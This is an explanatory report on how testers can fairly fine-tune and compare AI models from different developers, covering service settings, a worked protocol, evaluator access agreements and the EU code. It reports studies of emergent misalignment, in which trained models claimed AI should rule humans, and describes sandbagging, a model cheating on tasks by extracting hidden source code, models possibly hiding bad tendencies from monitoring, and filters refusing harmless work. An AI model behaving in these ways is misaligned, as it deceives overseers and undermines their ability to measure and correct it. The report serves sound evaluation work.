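Three passes through 500 examples produce about 188 updates with a batch size of 8 and about 47 with a batch size of 32. OpenAI lets customers set the batch size or leave it on automatic. Google's settings for supervised fine-tuning of Gemini include the number of passes, the adapter size and a learning rate multiplier, but not the batch size.

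The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. Google and OpenAI let customers multiply a rate the company has chosen, so a multiplier of 1 keeps the company's recommended rate. If the underlying rate is 0.00001 for one model and 0.0001 for another, the same multiplier gives the second model a rate ten times as high. By contrast, the cloud company Nebius shows customers how to train Llama 3.1 8B at a rate of exactly 0.00001.

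The same learning rate can still have different effects, because many training programs start with a low rate and raise it gradually. NVIDIA's *Hyperparameter Options*, for the company's training service, gives a default of 200 warm-up steps. A job with 188 updates would end before the warm-up did, and if the rate rose steadily, it would average about 47% of the target. Nebius's example has no warm-up, so the same 500 examples at the same nominal rate would change its model's weights much more.

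The companies expect customers to adjust settings for each job. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* recommends a higher learning-rate multiplier when the model doesn't seem to be converging, and one or two fewer passes when its answers become less varied than expected. AWS refers Bedrock customers to a different set of settings for each model. A tester who uses identical settings for every model may train some of them in a way their own developers would consider poor.

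### When to stop and how to run the result

Too many passes can make a model memorise its examples and do worse on new questions. To help customers avoid this, the services save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. According to Google Cloud's *Use checkpoints in Gemini model tuning*, jobs with fewer than 10 passes save roughly one checkpoint per pass, while longer jobs save about 10 in total. Customers can query each checkpoint separately, and the service uses the last one by default. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* also describes checkpoints as ready to use.

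Under a fair stopping rule, the tester chooses the checkpoints in advance. If one service saves a copy of the model after every pass through the training data and another saves only the final copy, the tester can pick the best of several copies of the first model but has only one copy of the second. To make the comparison fair, the tester can use only the points at which every service saves a copy, or run separate jobs of different lengths on the service that saves fewer.

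The settings for querying the finished model matter as much as those for training it. Google advises turning thinking off or to its lowest level after supervised fine-tuning, but this is hard to apply evenly because the lowest level differs between models. Google Cloud rejects requests to run Gemini 4 Neon or Hydrogen with minimal thinking, so their lowest level is "low". Neither model could be fine-tuned as of 23 November 2026, but a tester comparing either with a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash can't set both to minimal. For reinforcement fine-tuning, Google offers minimal and high thinking during training, and it makes sense to test at the level used in training.

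A tester may also want to force every model's answer into a fixed structure so that the marking program can read it. Google Cloud warns that this can lower the quality of answers from tuned Gemini models, because the training doesn't apply the same constraint. Applying the constraint to all models would look fair but could lower Gemini's scores. It is safer to let the models answer freely and write a marking program that accepts small differences in layout.

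### Differences the customer can't see

Customers cannot see some details of the training, whatever settings they enter. Google publishes the learning-rate multiplier but not the base rate it multiplies, and it could revise its recommended values between two jobs. Its June guide to reinforcement fine-tuning specified LoRA adapters, while the August version mentions only "adapters". Customers cannot tell whether the new wording is a simplification or reflects a change in method.

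Random variation is also hard to control. Training programs use a seed, a starting number for their random choices, and a tester who reuses the same seed and software can come close to repeating a run. NVIDIA lets customers set the seed. Google's list of settings for reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't include one, so a tester using that service can learn how much results vary by chance only by training the model several times.

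Safety checks can make the training data unequal. OpenAI screens training files and also tests tuned models, so a job can fail before or after training. If one company objects to 20 of the 500 examples and the tester removes them only for that company, the two models will learn from different data. The missing examples will probably be the most sensitive ones rather than a random 4%. In a study of how models handle hazardous chemistry, those 20 could matter more than the other 480.

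Model retirements may also make it impossible to repeat a study that was fair when it began. A Google customer asked in the forum thread *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models* how to replace a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that was due to shut down on 17 June 2026. Google opened Gemini 3.5 Flash to supervised fine-tuning, in preview, five days after that date, so a tester in the same position could not have trained the old and new models side by side.

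Open weights remove most of these problems. When Google trains an open model for a customer, it puts the finished weights in the customer's own storage, and the customer can move them elsewhere. A tester comparing only open-weight models can also run the same training program on the same machines for every model, with the same seed, batch size and warm-up.

### Three meanings of "the same"

Testers cannot match every setting across closed models, so they have to decide what to equalise. They can give each model the same data, use the same amount of computation on each, or train each until its score stops rising.

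One method is to train each model on the same examples, in the same format, for the same number of passes. Testers can use this method on both closed and open-weight models, and other groups can easily repeat it. It also addresses the practical question of what happens when a customer uploads a given file. Its weakness is that models learn at different speeds. If one model reaches its best score after one pass and another after five, a comparison after three passes measures the first model past its peak and the second before it.

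Identical computation suits questions about budgets, such as what someone could achieve with a fixed amount of hardware. A common rule of thumb for training all of a model's weights is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens processed over all passes. Suppose the dataset has 200,000 tokens and the tester makes three passes, so that D is 600,000. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, and one with 32 billion needs four times as many. To spend the same on both, the tester would have to give the smaller model twelve passes, which risks memorisation, or the larger one less than a single pass.

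The calculation usually can't be done for closed models because developers seldom publish N. The bill doesn't help much either. Google charges for the number of tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, and the price per token includes whatever margin the company chooses.

Training until the score stops rising suits elicitation best, because the tester can choose the settings that work for each model. But it costs more and makes it easier to try harder on one model than another, so the tester needs to set the number of attempts in advance. Long training is also more likely to teach a new ability than to bring out an existing one.

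Studies of propensities need care because a model that has learned its task better may also show stronger side effects. Suppose a tester trains two models to tutor politely and finds that one now flatters people more. If that model also became the more polite tutor, it may flatter more only because it learned more from the training. The tester can check this by comparing the models at checkpoints where they tutor equally well.

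For most outside comparisons, fine-tuning every model on identical data gives the best main result, because other groups can repeat it and the tester has little room to favour one model. A second set of runs, with each model trained until it stops improving, shows whether the ranking depends on how the fine-tuning was matched. Using identical computation is worthwhile mainly when all the models have open weights.

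### A worked protocol

A harmless invented skill makes a good trial because no model can have practised it. For example, a tester could make up a shorthand for chemical equations that lists substances in alphabetical order, each followed by a colon and its quantity, and replaces the arrow with ">". The equation for making water becomes "H2:2 O2:1 > H2O:2". A short program can check both the notation and whether the equation balances.

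The tester writes 900 problems: 500 for training, 100 for practice and 300 for the final test. Each example is well under 2,048 tokens, short enough even for Llama 4 Scout. In late November 2026, a reasonable set of models would be Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-4.1 on Microsoft Foundry if a trial job still ran there, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Before any training, the tester spends the same number of hours on prompts for each model, including prompts that explain the shorthand in full, and records each model's best score.

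1. **Pilot.** The tester trains each model on 50 examples for one pass, to confirm that the service accepts the file and that the result answers queries. Three more short jobs per model try half, one and two times the recommended learning rate. The tester keeps the rate with the best practice score, and no model gets a fourth try.
2. **Main runs.** Each model gets all 500 examples for three passes. The tester sets the batch size and adapter size to 8 wherever the service allows it, and records "unknown" where it doesn't. Each model goes through this five times, with the examples in a new order each time.
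3. **Control runs.** Each model trains three times on 500 geography questions with answers of similar length and no shorthand. The tester then gives it the chemistry test. Any change in the score comes from the process of training, such as shorter answers or lost reasoning, because the geography data can't teach the notation.
4. **Longer runs.** The tester trains each model for up to nine passes and stops at the first point where two further passes add less than two points to the practice score.
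5. **Final test.** All versions answer the 300 unseen problems with the same instructions, the same length limit and the lowest thinking level available. The tester also runs them at a higher thinking level and reports both scores.

The first three steps come to 12 jobs per model, or 48 in all. Google's default quota guarantees only one tuning job at a time, so the tester should allow several days or ask for a larger quota.

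Suppose one model scores 40% with the best prompt, an average of 82% after the main runs and an average of 45% after the control runs. Its fine-tuning gain is 42 points, of which about 5 would probably have come from any training. If its five main runs scored 78%, 80%, 82%, 84% and 86%, the average has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A second model with a similar spread and an average of 79% is 3 points behind, but the standard error of that difference is about 2 points, so another five runs could easily put the second model ahead. With one run each, the tester might have seen 78% for the first model and 82% for the second, and ranked them in the wrong order.

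The tester also logs every refused or failed job. Each entry gives the date, the model's full name, the settings, a fingerprint of the data file, the exact error, the stage where it occurred (upload, training, the check on the tuned model, or the first query), and what the tester changed before trying again. If a company rejects particular examples, the tester removes them from every model's dataset and repeats the affected runs. If it rejects the whole job, the tester reports the model as refused rather than giving it a score of zero.

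An automatic filter could refuse even this harmless dataset because it contains the word "nitrate". Recording such refusals shows how often the service blocks harmless work, which helps readers interpret refusals in more sensitive studies.

### Studies that trained several developers' models

The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked them questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the trained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

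In control experiments, training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a security class. So neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code alone could explain the result.

The models tested included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two versions of Mistral Small. The results varied widely. GPT-4o mini showed almost no misalignment unless the questions asked for answers in a code-like format. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba had specialised for programming, was the open-weight model most like GPT-4o. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the version that *Nature* published in 2026, reported a misalignment rate of about 50% with GPT-4.1.

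The models were not all trained the same way, so these figures are not a reliable ranking. The researchers fine-tuned the OpenAI models through OpenAI's hosted service, whose methods are undisclosed, and trained the open-weight models themselves using rank-32 adapters. Some of the gap between GPT-4o and Qwen could therefore come from the training procedure. The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini is safer because both went through the same service, although OpenAI may use different underlying settings for each.

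The same research also shows that fine-tuning with the same amount of computation can have different effects when the data differs. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on smaller sets of flawed code and repeated the examples so that the number of updates stayed the same. The models that saw fewer distinct examples became less misaligned.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) used only open-weight models in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, so they could run the training themselves and had much more control over it. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, on the same sets of bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. Misalignment appeared in all three families, in up to 40% of answers, but was weaker in Gemma. Because of the added control, that difference is better evidence about the models than the gap between GPT-4o and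 Qwen, but it is not conclusive, because a learning rate that suits Qwen may be too low for Gemma.

Fewer studies have compared reasoning settings across developers. In *Thought Crime*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on harmful advice with reasoning off, and found that it was still broadly misaligned when they tested it with reasoning on. A tester who measures a fine-tuned reasoning model only with reasoning off would not know whether its behaviour carries over when reasoning is on. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI also produced broad misalignment by reinforcement learning on o3-mini, but they worked only with OpenAI's models.

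Neither Turner and colleagues nor Betley and colleagues, who ran the original study, fine-tuned a Gemini or Claude model. Lack of access can't fully explain this, because Google and Amazon were already selling fine-tuning for some of these models in early 2025. A tester repeating the work in late November 2026 could add Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's public service if Google's checks allowed the data. The only Claude model on Amazon's June list dates from March 2024, so including a current one would require an agreement with Anthropic.

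## Getting fine-tuning access by agreement with a developer

A tester who wants to fine-tune a model that has no public fine-tuning service has to ask its developer. OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators several kinds of private access in 2025 and 2026. The deepest began in October 2026, when Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Neither that article nor METR's account of testing an OpenAI model in June 2026 mentions fine-tuning, so a tester who asks for it has few precedents to cite.

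### What a tester can ask for

The smallest request a tester can make is for a place in a researcher programme, which typically offers free or cheaper queries and sometimes higher usage limits. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges access and tokens from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. This help lets testers run more prompts and attempts, but it gives them no new way to train a model. They have to trust that they are querying the same model the public gets, and that the developer doesn't change it during the study.

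A helpful-only model gives the tester more because refusals no longer hide the model's knowledge. Charnock and colleagues still class it as query access, since the tester only sends questions and reads answers. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b for its worst-case study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so a helpful-only model with a browser might have shown much of the same improvement. A helpful-only model is less useful against sandbagging. In the auditing game, training models not to refuse recovered none of their hidden abilities.

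The tester also has to trust that the developer removed the refusals and nothing else. One check is to give the public model and the helpful-only version the same harmless questions. If the public model gets 74% on a school chemistry exam and the helpful-only version gets 60%, the helpful-only version may come from an earlier stage of training, or may have lost some skill when the developer retrained it.

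The developer could also run the training itself, to the tester's specification. The tester might ask it to train the helpful-only version on a file of 500 examples, for three passes at a batch size of 8, and to return every checkpoint with a record of the training loss. The tester keeps the final test questions private and queries the trained model through an ordinary connection. This request should be easier to grant than a private service because the developer doesn't have to open its training system to an outsider.

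But the tester has to trust the developer a lot. The developer picks the learning rate, may gain from a low score on a dangerous ability, and may have only a few busy engineers to spare before a release. If the developer trains the model carelessly, the result would look much like that of a model that fine-tuning can't improve much. A tester can catch the worst failures by adding a harmless invented skill, such as the chemical shorthand in the worked protocol above, to the training file. If the returned model can't write the shorthand, the training went wrong. If it can, the developer used the file, though perhaps with poor settings. For a stricter check, the tester could ask the developer to run the same procedure on an open-weight model, then compare the result with their own run on that model.

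With a private fine-tuning service, the tester uploads the data and starts the jobs. Charnock and colleagues call this "unfiltered fine-tuning" and place it in the middle of their three access levels. Its main advantage over developer-run training is speed. A tester who finds that the first file taught the wrong answer format can correct the file and train again the same afternoon. The tester still can't see settings the developer hides, and the developer may be able to read the training file.

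The deepest level of access described by Charnock and colleagues adds fine-tuning with a custom loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. In an ordinary fine-tuning service, the host fixes how training penalises wrong answers. With a custom formula, the tester could also penalise changes in the model's answers to unrelated questions, and so teach it chemistry while changing its other behaviour as little as possible.

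An evaluator can also work inside the developer's offices under any of these arrangements. There, the evaluator can read training logs, question the engineers and see how the developer made a helpful-only version, and so relies less on the developer's word. The developer still decides which systems the evaluator can open, and working on site doesn't by itself include permission to start a training job.

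### What outside evaluators have received

METR (2026) gives an unusually precise list of what it received from OpenAI for its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol: the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex software and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR doesn't define "railfree", though the name suggests a version with fewer safeguards. The list includes even a setup guide, so METR would probably have listed fine-tuning access if it had received it.

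Fine-tuning might also have helped METR estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. An evaluator with fine-tuning access could have trained a copy of the model to solve tasks within the rules and measured it again, though this might instead have taught the copy to cheat less visibly.

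For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR used tests, and Anthropic also gave it internal materials, written answers and interviews with key employees. Access to such information lets an evaluator check a developer's reasoning, including how hard the developer tried to elicit an ability, without repeating the experiments.

There is less evidence of fine-tuning access for government institutes. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported that the institute would get major new models before and after release. Charnock and colleagues describe some of what CAISI and UK AISI received later, mostly for testing safeguards. It is unclear from their summary whether either institute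 also trained a closed model. UK AISI has the skill to do so, because its researchers helped run the auditing game, but the models in that game were open-weight.

| Evaluator | Developer and subject | Date | Access described | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI and Apollo | Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | Less than a week of testing | Not covered by Charnock and colleagues |
| UK AISI and CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic, safeguards | 2025 | Several versions of safety classifiers, their scores, details of the safeguards' design and known weaknesses | Not covered by Charnock and colleagues |
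| METR | Anthropic, pilot risk report | October 2025 | Internal documents, written answers, staff interviews | Not among the private evidence METR lists |
| METR | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Final and "railfree" models, raw reasoning, setup guide, questionnaire answers | Not mentioned by METR |
| METR | Anthropic, internal systems | October 2026 | Six staff with company hardware and office space | Not mentioned by Reuters |
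| SecureBio | Anthropic, August risk report | October 2026 | Review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Not mentioned by Reuters |

Charnock and colleagues cite a precedent for fine-tuning, a 2023 OpenAI release that let people train models on their own data, but they list it among publicly available access methods. The release shows that a developer can run such a service safely enough to sell it, but it doesn't show that any developer has given an evaluator access to a newer, private model. Charnock and colleagues also found no sign that outside evaluators had tried the deepest kind of access, with gradients and custom training, on any closed model.

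When a report doesn't mention fine-tuning, readers can't tell whether the evaluator did any. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions and that it understood the review to be about confidentiality. A tester who needs to know whether an evaluator has ever trained a particular model should ask both the evaluator and the developer.

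### What the EU code requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to a written rule on fine-tuning access. Its safety chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, covers elicitation and access separately. The chapter lists fine-tuning as a way to elicit a model's abilities and as a kind of attack to test safeguards against, but its examples of access don't include fine-tuning.

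Companies that sign the chapter promise "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception such as sandbagging. Examples of these techniques include fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Testing teams must also get "adequate access to the model to conduct the model evaluations". The code's examples of such access include a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while it runs), gradients, logits (its raw scores for each possible next piece of text) and written reasoning, along with "the model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations implemented".

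Under the code, independent external evaluators are entitled to the same adequate access as the developer's own teams. A tester can use the code to argue for fine-tuning access, because external evaluations must meet its elicitation standard, the standard mentions fine-tuning, and access is adequate only if it lets the evaluator meet the standard. A tester who studies safeguards can also cite the clause on fine-tuning attacks. The glossary supports the argument too, because it defines "including" as introducing a minimum list that can be extended. Access to gradients would provide part of what fine-tuning requires, since a training program uses them to calculate how to change each weight, but the evaluator would still need permission to make the changes.

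A developer could reasonably reply that the code gives fine-tuning only as an example, and that the access examples apply "as appropriate". It could also fine-tune the model in-house and let the evaluator query the result. Or it could cite the code's instruction to match the elicitation abilities of likely misusers, and argue that testers don't need to fine-tune a model that those misusers can't. This argument is weaker where the concern is sandbagging.

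Charnock and colleagues think the code requires at least query access, including to helpful-only versions, and that fine-tuning access is one step above this minimum, at "the state of the art". They acknowledge that people could reasonably read the code differently.

Several other provisions would matter in a negotiation. The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, and it requires adequate computing budgets. It bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission. A training file arguably counts as a test input, so the tester and developer should agree in writing on whether the developer may screen it.

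The code also lets a developer go without an external evaluator if its model is similarly safe to one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. The code is voluntary. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared its external-testing requirement with the practices of eight developers. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as full signatories, and xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. The other four, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, are not on the list, which the Commission warns can lag behind new signatures.

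### Evaluators inside the developers' offices

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes Anthropic's version as access comparable to an employee's, in which evaluators could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Observing training would show evaluators what Anthropic did, but not how the model would respond to training on another five hundred examples.

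Reuters reported the first detailed terms on 15 October. Six METR employees get roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If Anthropic's risk teams can start fine-tuning jobs, METR's staff may be able to as well, but Reuters doesn't report whether either group can. Even if they can, not knowing the architecture could hinder training studies, because an evaluator who doesn't know how many weights a model uses can't match the amount of computation in a training run to that of a run on another developer's model.

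Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those in the third get employee-like access and similar publication rights. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the first.

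Reuters gives no comparable terms for OpenAI. A tester should therefore ask both companies in writing whether an embedded evaluator may start a fine-tuning job, on which models and with whose data, and whether the evaluator may publish the settings and the result.

Embedding solves a problem that fine-tuning can't. METR worries that future models with fewer apparent bad tendencies may only have learned to hide them from the developer's monitoring. It thinks an ordinary test before release can't check this, because the answer depends on how the developer trained the model. An evaluator with both kinds of access could look through the training records for signs of training pressure to hide bad tendencies, then train a copy of the model to see whether the hidden behaviour comes back.

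### Proposals for deeper access, and the objections to them

Researchers were proposing ways to open closed models to outsiders well before these agreements. The proposals share the idea of structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and gives evaluators a controlled interface with more functions than customers get. Charnock and colleagues build on a 2023 report by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager about the access researchers need, and on 2024 work by Stephen Casper and colleagues that distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access. Evaluators with black-box access can only send queries, while those with grey-box access can also reach some of the model's internals and those with white-box access can reach all of them.

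Charnock and colleagues match the depth of access to how much a new model has changed. They think query access may suit a minor update, and fine-tuning access may suit a release with a significant jump in ability. White-box access may suit a step-change, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the test. They describe the middle level as clearly feasible for today's developers. On that view, fine-tuning access matters most for the new, strong models that public fine-tuning services usually leave out.

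Developers have reason to fear leaks. Evaluators who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its words can infer details of its size and design, and those who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every operation, and limiting staff to the material their task requires. The concern is easier to answer for fine-tuning, because companies have sold hosted fine-tuning of models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash without handing over the weights. A private service for testers need not expose more than these commercial ones.

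Weakened safeguards are a more serious worry. A fine-tuned model may answer dangerous questions, and a dishonest evaluator could use it, or a helpful-only model, to plan a cyberattack. Training files and methods for bypassing safeguards could also leak. But an agreement covers only a few vetted people, and the developer can delete their fine-tuned models when the study ends. A leaked training file is also of limited use against a closed model that the public cannot fine-tune, unless someone steals the weights or the developer later opens a fine-tuning service. The case for private access is therefore stronger than the case for public access, provided the evaluator stores its files as carefully as the developer would.

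Concerns about cost are harder to answer because the safeguards take staff time. Staff have to set up accounts, monitor their use and support the evaluators, often just before a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that the two sides don't have to negotiate each agreement from scratch. Some technical solutions are further from being practical. Secure enclaves, protected computing environments that would let an evaluator study a model without seeing its confidential details, still need every party online at the same time, and such tools remain inefficient for very large computations. A hosted fine-tuning service can operate without these tools.

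During a longer testing period, the developer may still be changing the model. If it replaces the test version before testing ends, the results from the fine-tuned copies will apply to a model that it may never release. The agreement should therefore name a fixed version and require the developer to keep it available until the evaluator has finished.

The remaining objection, from outside the companies, is that an evaluator who relies on a developer for access may hesitate to criticise it. METR itself warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation as robust oversight. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that the companies choose the reviewers.

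Financial ties add to the problem. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, evaluators must be independent of the developer and should not, for example, own its shares or receive its funding. Yet Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will directly fund the work of Accenture, the consulting company it named as its first embedded evaluator, and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Under the EU code, an evaluator is not independent if it depends financially on the developer, though whether a company of Accenture's size depends on one client is debatable.

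There is some evidence that an evaluator can accept private access and still disagree in public. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research and development in Anthropic's February risk report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR takes no payment for this work, which helps, but one case can't show how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings threatened a release.

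A legal duty to engage outside evaluators would make them less dependent on voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed requiring frontier developers to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. An evaluator engaged under such a law may still lack fine-tuning access unless the law or a supporting standard specifies it.

### What a shared minimum would have to specify

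Separate agreements tend to follow relationships between particular organisations. METR lists eleven model evaluation reports between January 2025 and September 2026. It worked with the developer on eight, all covering OpenAI or Anthropic models. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models and involved no company. None of the reports covers a Google, Meta or xAI model. METR had a formal agreement for GPT-5.6 Sol but reported no training access, whereas it could train an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-R1 without asking anyone.

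Access can also differ within one company, as it does across Anthropic's tiers. If SecureBio and METR both wanted to measure how much fine-tuning improves Claude's knowledge of biology, the terms of their agreements could determine which of them was able to run and publish the study.

One existing proposal would preserve the gaps between developers. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for external testing, and Charnock and colleagues report that the forum recommends fine-tuning access where users can fine-tune the model. This is sensible for measuring what customers could do, but applied alone, it would let testers fine-tune Gemini 3.8 Flash and not Gemini 4 Argon. A common scale needs a rule that doesn't depend on what each developer offers its customers.

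Such a rule would have to specify which models it covers. "Frontier models" is too vague, because a developer could offer last year's model. A better version might cover each developer's most capable released model, within 30 days of release, in both its ordinary and helpful-only forms. The rule would also have to specify the fine-tuning method. Supervised fine-tuning is the easiest to match across companies, but it can damage a reasoning model's chain of thought, so the minimum should let the tester include reasoning in the training examples or exclude the chain of thought from the training loss. The rule could also require reinforcement fine-tuning for reasoning models, with the same grader for every developer.

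Each service should let the tester set the number of passes and the batch size, and should disclose the learning rate, warm-up and adapter size. A developer that considers one of these a trade secret could give it to the tester in confidence. Each service should also save checkpoints at agreed points, accept examples up to an agreed length, and apply the same content rules as the other services.

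The agreement should set the access period as carefully as the technical terms. The worked protocol above takes 12 training jobs per model. If each job took six hours and the service ran one at a time, training alone would take three days. A tester with less than a week, as UK AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would then have little time to find good prompts, run the tests or repeat a failed job. With 20 business days, the tester could finish the protocol and investigate a surprising result. The period should start when a small trial job succeeds, so that a week of broken permissions doesn't use up a quarter of it.

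Finally, the minimum has to cover who may apply and what they may publish. An evaluator should be able to report the settings, the scores and every fine-tuning job the developer refused. The developer should be able to redact only categories of information fixed in advance, and the evaluator should be able to dispute redactions publicly. Developers should apply the same security requirements to every applicant and give written reasons when they reject one. If a developer won't meet part of the minimum, it should name that part before testing begins, so that the evaluator can decide whether to change the study for every model or proceed without fine-tuning that developer's model.

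## Comparing models when only some have been fine-tuned

A tester who could fine-tune only some of the models in a study can report the results in three ways: prompted scores for every model, the best score each model reached by any means, or prompted and fine-tuned scores in separate columns. The choice can change the ranking. Suppose four models, A, B, C and D, attempt the same 100 tasks. The tester fine-tunes A and B, but the developers of C and D don't allow it.

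| Model | Prompted score | Fine-tuned score | Best score by any means |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 56 | 56 |
| B | 46 | 52 | 52 |
| C | 50 | No access | 50 |
| D | 58 | No access | 58 |

### What each way of reporting can support

Prompted scores alone put the models in the order D, C, B, A. This comparison treats every model alike, can be repeated by other groups, and shows what people get from these models without training them. But it is a poor guide to the most the models can do. For example, a reader would see only A's prompted score of 40, even though the tester knows A can reach 56 with fine-tuning.

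Ranking the models by their best score from any method gives the order D, A, B, C. A moves from last to second and C from second to last, although the tester learned nothing new about C. The new order doesn't show that A's developer built a more capable model than C's. Each score is still useful as a minimum for its own model, since someone has actually got A to score 56. The ranking may also be right if the tester only wants to measure what ordinary customers could do with each model today, using methods open to them. In that case A belongs above C because customers can fine-tune A.

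Reporting prompted and fine-tuned scores in separate columns keeps all the evidence. The prompted column covers four models and the fine-tuned column covers only A and B. B leads A by 6 points before fine-tuning and trails by 4 afterwards. This format gives no overall winner, and readers who want one will take the highest number in each row, which brings back the problem with best scores. The tester can discourage this by writing "no access" in the empty cells and adding the reason, such as a refusal, a failed job or a request the developer never answered. Separate columns are the best choice for most outside comparisons, with any headline ranking drawn from the prompted column.

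### What existing programmes do

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 frontier systems over two years. UK AISI combined the results into trends, without labelling models or companies, and warned readers not to use them to compare developers. In an appendix, it acknowledged that it may be underestimating models' maximum capabilities because it often has no access to fine-tuning services, doesn't use as much computation as it could when models answer, and doesn't always build custom software for agents. "Often" implies that it had fine-tuning access to some models, but readers can't tell which.

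Combined results are more useful for showing a trend than for ranking models. If the lack of fine-tuning lowers every model's score by about the same amount, the trend line is too low but its slope is right. The slope will be wrong if the amount fine-tuning would have added changes over time. Suppose fine-tuning would have added 15 points to the best model of 2023 but only 5 points to the best model of 2025, because the newer one follows instructions better. The measured scores would then rise by 10 points more than the models' real ability did.

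*AI Security Institute* (2025), a UK government factsheet about the trends report, describes the report as a picture of what frontier systems "can and cannot currently do". The tests are much better evidence of what a system can do than of what it cannot, because a model that failed might have succeeded after fine-tuning.

CAISI, the US government's institute for testing AI, does compare named models. It has evaluated several Chinese ones, including DeepSeek's earlier models and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put 35 models on one scale using a method from school testing, item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

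p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together from the models' results on 16 benchmarks, using a scale on which a model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. It then converted the abilities to points, with every 200 points tripling a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 got 1,260 points, Claude Opus 4.6 got 999, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and GPT-5.4 mini got 749. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model was about eight months behind the frontier.

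To make the comparison even, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, used the same agent software for every model, and controlled how many tokens each could use. It ran DeepSeek V4 with the settings its developer recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check for errors. CAISI doesn't mention fine-tuning, so its results are best read as prompted scores. They are a fair basis for comparing the models as released. But DeepSeek V4 has open weights, and the evaluation doesn't show what people could get from it by training it further.

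That omission could matter more than CAISI's margin of error, which is 28 points either way for DeepSeek V4. If fine-tuning raised the model's success rate on typical tasks from 50% to 60%, its odds of success would rise from 1 to 1.5, a gain of about 70 points on CAISI's scale. The margin covers statistical uncertainty in the scores CAISI measured, so it doesn't account for the effect of training that nobody tried.

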